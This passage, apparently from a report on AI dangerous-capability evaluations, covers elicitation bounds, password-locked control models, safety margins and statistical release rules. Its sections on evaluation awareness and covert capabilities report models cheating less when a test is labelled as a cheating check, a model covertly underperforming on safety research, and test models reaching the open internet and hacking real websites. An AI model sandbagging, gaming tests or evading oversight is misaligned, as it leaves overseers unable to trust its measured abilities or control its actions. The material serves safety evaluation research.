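| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Better |
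| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. It made little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the tasks and browsing rarely helped. Most failures there came from general weaknesses that OpenAI's ordinary training had already tried to fix, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods on the hacking challenges, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional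 ones. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High threshold in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI cited both findings in support of the release.

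The second finding has stronger evidence than the first. The researchers did not give the rival models the same special training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. However, the baseline was changing as new models came out, and two of the rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, were released too late for the SecureBio tests. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little to what is available, could together push open models past the threshold.

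The first finding depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below the threshold. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter, which can miss something. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the model's true ceiling may be higher than the one they measured. Their training data was small and left out whole skills, their scaffolding was basic, and more extensive training might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

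The study is still a better model for an upper bound than a report on refusals, because it specifies the attacker and reports an attempt to do what that attacker would do. Readers who think the budget is too small or the tools are too simple know which assumption to challenge.

### Positive controls

Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks. The models may have lacked the skill, or the tools may have been broken, the time limit too short or the scoring wrong. Some success with hints suggests that the networks worked, but Wallace and colleagues had no human results to compare with, only an expectation that a professional could solve all five.

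A positive control is a run of the test procedure on a subject known to have the ability. Biologists use them routinely, because a negative virus test means little if the test also comes back negative on a sample full of the virus. Similarly, a model's failure at a task is informative only if a model that could do the task would have succeeded under the same procedure.

A human expert or a stronger model can show that the task is possible in the test environment, but not that the evaluators are good at drawing out an ability that a model does not readily display. To test that, they need a control model whose ability is real but hard to reach, such as a password-locked model.

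Suppose Larch's evaluators take an older model that can break into 25 of the 100 practice networks, and modify it to show that ability only when given a password. A separate team, which does not know the password, then tries every method it used on Larch on the locked model. If the team gets 24 break-ins, Larch's score of 11 looks like a fair measure. If it gets 9, the procedure has missed most of the ability in a model known to have crossed the threshold of 20, and Larch's 11 cannot support a bound below that threshold.

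One control is a small sample. If the procedure exposes the hidden ability in all ten of ten locked models, the formula for clean runs gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 26 percent on the share of such models it would miss. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 successes in a row. Few developers will build 59 locked models, so in practice evaluators can use the controls to detect a bad procedure more easily than to certify a good one.

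The control also has to resemble the case it stands for. Even a careless tester will probably bring out some of the ability of a model that can break into 90 networks, so success with that model is little evidence that the tester would succeed with models near the threshold of 20. A lock that researchers have trained into a model may also be easier or harder to undo than whatever would lead a model to hold back by itself.

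### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. It could make an upper bound on the model's capability unreliable, because evaluators have measured only how the model performs in tests, and it may perform differently in use.

Anthropic now looks inside its models for awareness that they are being tested. An AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines transcripts of the company's behavioural tests, and another model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's belief that it was being tested appears to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached this level for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier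 models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Because these tests measured conduct rather than capability, the 43 percent figure does not show how often the model hid its abilities in capability tests.

In an experiment described in August, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating. When the researchers presented a coding test as a check for cheating, this model cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that the evaluation rewarded not cheating. The same change of wording had no significant effect on the model before that training. Anyone who measured the trained model's cheating only in tests labelled as checks for cheating would have set the bound too low.

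A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it, and it might also underperform when it is not being tested. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. Those tasks differ from dangerous-capability evaluations, but the report means that evaluators can no longer assume that deliberate underperformance happens only in models built to do it.

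OpenAI's framework allows two responses to sandbagging. Evaluators can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or they can use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. One way to estimate that score is to look at models with similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a different purpose and found that gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as o4-mini, which matched it on general tests. If a model did far worse on dangerous tasks than models of similar general ability, evaluators would have reason to suspect sandbagging, although gaps in its training data could also explain the low scores.

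Anthropic instead argues that its models are not yet good enough at hiding things. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model known only as Model 2. The first claim in the report's case on misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, quotes the company's definition of these capabilities, which covers a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. A model without that ability could not systematically hide its other abilities from evaluators.

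The evidence comes from tests of the skills a model would need to conceal misalignment. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists these as reasoning without writing it down, keeping particular thoughts out of written reasoning, disguising actions, and choosing when to act. The models did badly at all of them. Much of the rest of the case depends on this result, because Anthropic has not seen signs of certain kinds of severe misalignment, and that is evidence against such misalignment only if the models could not have hidden the signs.

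thezvi's main objection is that these findings themselves come from evaluations. A model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose, so the claim partly assumes what it is meant to establish. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice every sign. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Still, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true of current models and expects it to become less so.

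Anthropic concedes much of this. It lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness may also be more common, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. It also accepts that if its claim about covert capabilities is false, many of its other claims fail too. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 to describe alignment risk as "very low". In its August report, it raised its overall rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

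Outside checks have been limited. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but they worked only from the report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not its measurements. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, and removed nothing. The trend also counts against the claim. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

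### How far a correction can go

A developer might hope to allow for all this by adding a large enough margin to the test result. Suppose Larch's developer has recorded how many networks each of 20 earlier models broke into before release, and the most that anyone achieved with it in the following year. The largest increase was 8. If Larch does not differ from the earlier models in any way that affects the increase, each of the 21 models is equally likely to have the largest one, so the chance that Larch's exceeds 8 is at most 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Adding 8 to Larch's score of 11 gives an upper bound of 19, just below the threshold of 20.

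This would be a reasonable bound based on evidence, but it assumes that next year will resemble the years in the records. If Larch is the first of these models to recognise tests, or if someone invents a technique as important as teaching models to use tools, we could predict little about its gap from the old ones. A larger allowance would cover more of these surprises, but the records don't show how large it should be.

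Without some limit on the attacker, only the maximum allowance is enough. Someone with unlimited money could keep training Larch until it matched the best model anyone knows how to build, and by then Larch's original abilities would hardly matter. Wallace and colleagues could call their estimate a worst case only because they had fixed the attacker's budget and skills, so their ceiling does not apply to a government with a hundred times the money.

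Deliberate underperformance is a different problem. Mahran proved that a capable model can exactly imitate a weaker one, but the proof applies to evaluators who only observe behaviour. Further training can get around this because it changes the model, and in most of the experiments with hidden abilities it revealed them. However, those models did not try to resist the training. Evaluators have much less evidence about models that understand the purpose of the training and try to resist it.

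So no finite correction gives an upper bound that holds against everyone forever. A developer can defend a narrower claim, such as that an attacker with a stated budget, using methods not much better than today's, will not get Larch past 20 networks within a year. This may be enough for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can test again when a better method appears and restrict the model if the bound no longer holds. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so the bound has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

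## Estimating a capability level and leaving a margin below the threshold

Larch's threshold is a number of networks, but many thresholds are based on the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, such as a hacking operation that would take a professional several days. To place a model on such a scale, evaluators need tasks graded by difficulty and a rule for how often a model must succeed at a given difficulty to count as having reached it.

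### Reading a level off a difficulty curve

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a simple way to estimate a model's capability level. Irregular has the model attempt tasks at each difficulty level several times and plots its success rate against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100 percent and falls through a middle range to near zero. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10 percent.

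METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies the same idea to software tasks and measures difficulty by how long a human expert takes. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. This length refers to the expert's working time, and models usually finish several times faster.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, and METR (2026) gives the formula. For a task that takes an expert time t,

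success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the level at any chosen success rate p:

level = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50 percent the level is h. At 10 percent it is h × 9^(1/β), which is always higher. Suppose Larch has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours on hacking tasks, and its developer has set a second threshold at tasks of 30 hours. If β is 1, Larch's level is 4 hours at 50 percent, far below the threshold, but 36 hours at 10 percent on the same curve, which is above it.

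| Slope (β) | Level at 80% success | Level at 50% success | Level at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 36 hours |
| 0.6 | 24 minutes | 4 hours | 156 hours |

The more cautious reading makes sense when an attacker can try many times, but repeated attempts at the same task often end the same way. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate of 10 percent may therefore mean that the model always succeeds at one task in ten and always fails at the others. Such a model is still useful to an attacker who can choose among many targets. If an attack allows only one try at one target, the 10 percent reading exaggerates the danger.

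The cautious reading, the 10 percent horizon, also depends more on the shape of the curve. In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at a little over one hour. The formula then gives a 10 percent horizon of about 500 hours, although no task in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours. METR also tried counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this change could only improve the model's record, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. The 10 percent horizon would fall to about 90 hours. Reading the level from the plotted success rates, without a formula, avoids this extrapolation but requires tasks so hard that the model fails at least 90 percent of the time.

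### When a model solves nearly all the tasks

A level read off the curve is a best estimate, whichever success rate the evaluators choose. An upper bound also needs a confidence level, and the supply of hard tasks matters even more for setting one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95 percent interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is five and a half times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it.

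METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 reliably. With so few consistent failures, a curve of success rate by task length that drops just past the longest task fits the results nearly as well as one that drops much later. If a model solved every task on every attempt, the results would set no upper limit on its capability.

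METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval reaching 20 hours 25 minutes, but said it would be surprised if the true figure were above 20 hours. It based this judgement on working with the model and on the model's other scores, and it may well have been right. But a developer that lowered its upper bound for such reasons would be relying on the evaluators' impressions, because the time-horizon test could not rule out the higher figure.

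The problem has grown since then. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still judged it likely that Mythos 5 could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. One reason was that its results looked roughly consistent with the existing trend.

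For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Later in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

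The interval also leaves out errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual experts' times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where no expert finished a task, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80 percent of those estimates fall within a factor of 4. ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the intervals became only 14 percent wider. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

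The choice of tasks can matter as much. When METR (2026) switched to a larger suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed.

### When a shortage of hard tests looks like safety

When evaluators fit a curve, a shortage of hard tasks produces a wide interval, which shows that the estimate is uncertain. They get no such sign if they report only the most dangerous thing they saw a model do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens in that case.

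They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test detected the model succeeding. A function r gives the sensitivity of the tests at each level, meaning how readily they detect an ability that the model has. If the model's true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

exp(−∫ from x to y of r(u) du).

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the tests between x and y, because the estimate stays at or below x only if all of those tests miss. With constant sensitivity k, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/k below the true level.

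Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and let models improve by one level per time step. With highly sensitive tests, evaluators detect the crossing half a step late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they detect it 1.5 steps late, and the chance that they still miss it when models reach level 10 is just under 10 percent. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to write harder tests, evaluators with the weaker set have a 40 percent chance of missing the crossing. Under the same formula, a model at level 10 would then receive an average estimate of about 5.4, instead of about 8 without the drop. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 percent.

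Concentrating on hard tests also has a drawback, because evaluators with few tests below level 6 badly underestimate models approaching that level, and the first detection may surprise them. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests well above it.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can never be too high. It falls further below the true capability level as AI models move beyond the well-tested range. Bova and colleagues give several reasons why test sensitivity may fall at the top of the scale, including that competition draws money away from testing and that AI models may have an incentive to underperform.

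### What the margin has to cover

A developer that expects its estimate to be too low can act before the estimate reaches the threshold. The distance between the estimate at which it acts and the threshold is the safety margin, which some policies call a buffer. The margin has to cover measurement error, the elicitation gap, and any growth in ability before the next test. Growth matters even to a developer that tests every model before release, because it keeps training models between tests and its own staff may already be using them.

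The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale, provides a realistic growth rate for an example. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index measures general ability, so it would be a poor scale for a real danger threshold, but the arithmetic would be the same on a better scale.

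A developer might set a threshold of 180 points and test every six months. At the usual growth rate of 14 points a year, the best models would gain 7 points between tests. If the developer also allows 3 points for measurement error and 4 for gains from later elicitation (both figures are invented), its margin is 14 points, so it must apply the stronger safeguards to any model that scores 166 or more. The safeguards would then begin about a year before the best models reached 180.

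Adding the allowances is conservative because it assumes that each one will be needed in full at the same time. If the measurement error and the elicitation gap vary independently, the developer could combine them as √(3² + 4²) = 5 and leave a margin of 12 points. Testing every three months would reduce the margin by another 3.5 points, but evaluators would have less time for each test.

When capability is measured by task length, a developer sets the margin by dividing the threshold by a factor for each allowance. METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, which is roughly a fourfold increase in six months. To allow for six months of that growth alone, a developer with a threshold of 30 hours would have to act when its estimate reached about 7 hours. If it instead used the 109-day doubling time that METR had calculated from its previous task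 suite, it could wait until the estimate reached about 9 hours.

However, a tenfold increase in task length may not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for a model rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily on longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold safety margin would give a developer far less protection at the short end of the scale than at the long end.

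### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, measured the margin in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Doubling the efficiency of a method counts the same as doubling the computing power. The company committed to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute during training. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, with tests designed to trigger at the ability level models would reach with about a sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous.

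If models became dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would fall just short of triggering them, and the company would test again at 396. That test would trigger, and effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching 600. Training could continue within that margin while the evaluators finished their work.

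The factor of 1.5 also had to cover measurement error and later elicitation, and it was small for that purpose. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth a factor of more than five, so just one that the evaluators had not used could push the model in the example past the danger level. Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months to catch such improvements. It also expected the buffer to let it keep most released models available if it later found that it had underestimated them.

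To set the buffer, Anthropic had to know what test score a model would get with a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company acknowledged that the tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

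The review found other lapses. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though Anthropic believed the tests were unlikely to have missed much ability. The latest round also finished three days after the three-month deadline because the evaluators took extra time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed tests. Better elicitation reduces the part of the margin that covers missed ability, but the longer interval doubles the part that covers growth between rounds, from 3.5 to 7 points on the Epoch index.

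Google DeepMind's 2024 framework introduced early warning evaluations, which are meant to flag a model that may reach a capability threshold before the next round of tests. The company aimed to run them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also aimed to design them to leave "an adequate safety buffer", which it has not tied to a fixed multiple. A 2025 revision called the trigger an alert threshold and allowed the company to move it, or to test more often, if progress was making the buffer too small.

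Unlike a fixed multiple, this approach can adapt when progress speeds up, but it gives outsiders no number to check. The gap in Anthropic's tests was recognisable as a failure because the company had published a figure the tests were supposed to meet.

### Jumps and faster growth

Each of these margins includes a forecast of how fast models will improve. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch index, five points above the previous record of 169. A gain of that size would normally take more than four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) noted that the new score was above the earlier trend. In the example with a threshold of 180, a five-point jump on top of six months' ordinary growth would leave only 2 of the 7 points set aside for measurement error and later elicitation.

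One dangerous skill can also improve more than a general index shows. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, while the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If a developer's previous model had been just below the trigger for exploitation, and its growth allowance covered six months, one new model could have used up the allowance as soon as it was trained.

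Forecasters who study these trends closely have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, already somewhat above what the long-term trend implied. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. If evaluators assume that a model is close to the trend when tests can no longer bound it, as METR partly did with Mythos 5, they will underestimate it if capability has jumped above the trend.

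Capability growth may have sped up. In a study of Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports these figures and finds them unsurprising. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Outsiders can check only part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

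The published scores could also be interpreted another way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph, which uses a related index called AECI, and the points fit quite well with a sudden jump at the first Mythos model followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argues that a jump isn't the whole explanation, and dprkay's version also includes faster growth after the jump.

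A developer's response should depend on how much of the change was a one-time jump and how much was faster growth. After a single jump, the developer can measure the new level and go back to its old growth allowance. If growth has permanently doubled, the six-month allowance rises from 7 points to 14, or to somewhere between 9 and 21 if METR's interval also applies to the Epoch index. The developer could instead keep the allowance at 7 points by testing every three months, but Anthropic gave up that schedule in 2024 because it led to rushed work. Another jump the size of Fable 5.2's would also use up 5 of those 7 points.

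## Choosing how cautious the release rule should be

A developer can use statistics to calculate what a test rules out at 95 or 99 percent confidence, but not to choose which level to require. Records of earlier models are also not enough to determine how large a safety margin to leave. A higher confidence level or a larger margin makes the developer less likely to clear a dangerous model but more likely to restrict a safe one, so the developer has to decide how bad each error would be.

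### The expected-cost rule

Suppose the tests are over and the developer has estimated how likely it is that Larch is dangerous, meaning above the threshold. If it releases Larch without the stronger safeguards, the expected cost is the probability that Larch is dangerous times the cost of a false clearance. If it restricts Larch, the expected cost is the probability that Larch is safe times the cost of a needless restriction. It should release Larch when

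P(dangerous) × cost of a false clearance ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless restriction.

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of a false clearance gives

P(dangerous) / P(safe) ≤ 1 / loss ratio.

The left side is the odds that Larch is dangerous. With a loss ratio of 100, the developer releases Larch only if those odds are at most 1 to 100, which is a probability of just under 1 percent.

The odds of danger after a test equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. The developer can therefore release Larch if the likelihood ratio is no higher than

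1 / (loss ratio × prior odds).

Kaur uses this formula to work out how many clean trials, meaning trials without a success, a release requires. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must be 1/100 or lower. If "dangerous" means a success rate of 1 percent and "safe" means half that, the developer needs 915 clean trials. It needs 9,204 if the dangerous rate is 0.1 percent, and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. The numbers are high partly because the two rates are close together. If a safe model never succeeded, 459 clean trials would be enough for a dangerous rate of 1 percent.

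The number of clean trials needed also depends on the prior odds. In the 1 percent case, a developer that starts with a 10 percent estimate that Larch is dangerous needs 478 clean trials, while one that starts at 90 percent needs 1,351. Under the formula, a developer that starts below about 1 percent can release Larch without any test. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to start with a low estimate, and outsiders should ask what that estimate is based on.

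### What a stricter test costs

Suppose the developer's limit for Larch is a 1 percent success rate on one practice network, and Larch passes only if it fails every trial. The formula for clean runs gives 299 trials to rule out a 1 percent rate at 95 percent confidence, and 459 at 99 percent. A model exactly at the limit would pass the 299-trial test about 5 percent of the time and the 459-trial test about 1 percent of the time.

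A safe model is also more likely to fail the longer test. If Larch's true rate is 0.2 percent, well below the limit, it will still succeed occasionally, and more trials make a success more likely. Larch would pass 299 trials about 55 percent of the time and 459 trials about 40 percent of the time.

If 1,000 models were tested, half with a rate of 1 percent and half with a rate of 0.2 percent, the 95 percent rule would lead to about 25 false clearances and 225 needless restrictions. The 99 percent rule would lead to about 5 false clearances and 300 needless restrictions. The stricter rule prevents 20 false clearances but adds 75 needless restrictions, so it is better if a false clearance is more than about four times as bad as a needless restriction.

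If the developer runs more trials and allows a few successes, it can impose fewer needless restrictions without giving up protection. The table shows how many trials are needed for each number of allowed successes, and how often a safe model with a success rate of 0.2 percent would pass.

| Successes allowed | Trials at 95% confidence | Safe model passes | Trials at 99% confidence | Safe model passes |
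|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 459 | 40% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 662 | 62% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% | 1,001 | 86% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% | 1,307 | 95% |

A test of 1,001 trials that allows three successes clears fewer models at the limit, and more of the safe ones, than a test of 299 trials that allows none. The evaluators must choose a row before they start, and the trials must be independent. If each trial is cheap, the expense of 700 more may be very small compared with the harm from either error. For slow tasks such as network intrusions, the extra trials could be too expensive, and then the developer has to trade one error against the other.

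### Caps and worst cases

A regulator that does not want to put a price on a catastrophe can instead cap its probability and require every release to stay below the cap. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects caps from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many regulators require a company to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

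A cap on the probability that a model is dangerous implies a loss ratio. Releasing a model at 1 percent but not above treats a false clearance as 99 times as bad as a needless restriction. But a fixed cap does not change with the benefits of release. If hospitals could use Larch to repair their software, and this doubled the harm of restricting it needlessly, the expected-cost rule would allow release at twice the odds of danger. A regulator can still make a cap depend on the size of the harm. The Dutch nuclear rule lowers the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred for an accident that would kill ten times as many people.

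Another option is to release the model only if the result would be acceptable in the worst case that the evidence has not ruled out. A rule that requires an upper bound on capability to lie below a threshold does this, and the confidence level determines which cases count as ruled out.

The three rules can give different answers on the same evidence. Suppose the developer concludes there is a 3 percent chance that Larch is dangerous. The expected-cost rule permits release if the loss ratio is 32 or less. A 1 percent cap forbids release whatever the loss ratio. Under a worst-case rule, the developer restricts Larch unless it is willing to dismiss a 3 percent possibility as implausible. The worst-case rule is also harder to apply when withholding the model could end badly too, for example if defenders without Larch overlook a flaw that attackers then find. Comparing only the worst outcome of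 each choice might then favour either one.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates what could be lost by requiring a worst-case guarantee. It considers the pace of AI development at a leading company when a regulator doesn't know how much safety research reduces the danger. The regulator promises to cap the risk of catastrophe each month and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, and it must keep both promises even at the lowest research productivity it cannot rule out. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has proposed a cap of 1 percent per company per month, which would add up to about 11 percent over a year.

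In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. One policy lowers this to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep both promises. It first puts all computing power into safety research, then develops the models on the original schedule while spare computing power still goes to safety. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. If the regulator knew that productivity was at the scenario's central value, a policy of this type could reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent. Much of the loss therefore comes from uncertainty, which better evidence about safety research could reduce. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, so these numbers are more useful for understanding how the trade-off works than for estimating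 its size.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A worst-case rule needs a way to decide which possibilities are plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) offer one based on Bayesian probability in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They meant it for a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes before the system takes it, but the reasoning also applies to deciding whether to release a model.

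Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, it may miss a danger that only the correct member foresees. If it always adopts the most alarming prediction, it will never underestimate the danger, but one member with a far-fetched theory can block everything. They therefore take the most alarming prediction among the theories that remain reasonably probable given the data.

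To do this, they rank the theories by their current probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious. Let δ be the chance of error that the user will accept. If α is less than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

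true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The proof does not require independent observations. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound. They multiply each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and choose the theory with the highest product. Once there is enough data, the probability of harm this theory predicts is never below the true probability, but the proof does not show how much data is needed.

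Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. They also assume that someone has specified what counts as harm and calculated the probabilities accurately. For a release decision, the list may be the weakest point. If a developer considers many theories about Larch's skills but none in which Larch fails tests on purpose, the most alarming theory on the list could still be too optimistic.

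Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose one of ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The guardrail blocked any option whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every option, so the agent rarely died but earned little. It blocked very little when α was close to 1, and the agent died often. Taking more risk increased the reward at first, but with a limit of 10 percent, early deaths eventually reduced it. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over all the theories.

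The guarantee requires a very cautious choice of α. The game had 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at the start, so a guarantee with a 5 percent chance of error needs an α below about 1 in 20,000. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often in practice than the proof guaranteed, but mostly because it overestimated the harm of fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to limit this overcaution without underestimating harm.

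Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10 percent, because taking a 10 percent risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93 percent chance of dying. Similarly, a developer that accepts a 1 percent risk with each release has a 22 percent chance of at least one disaster in 25 releases, if the risks are independent.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

All these rules could apply to harm instead of to a model's abilities. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size. For example, it might forbid a release that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Larch's threshold of 20 networks does not depend on how many attackers there are or how well real networks are protected, so it may represent a much larger or smaller risk if these change.

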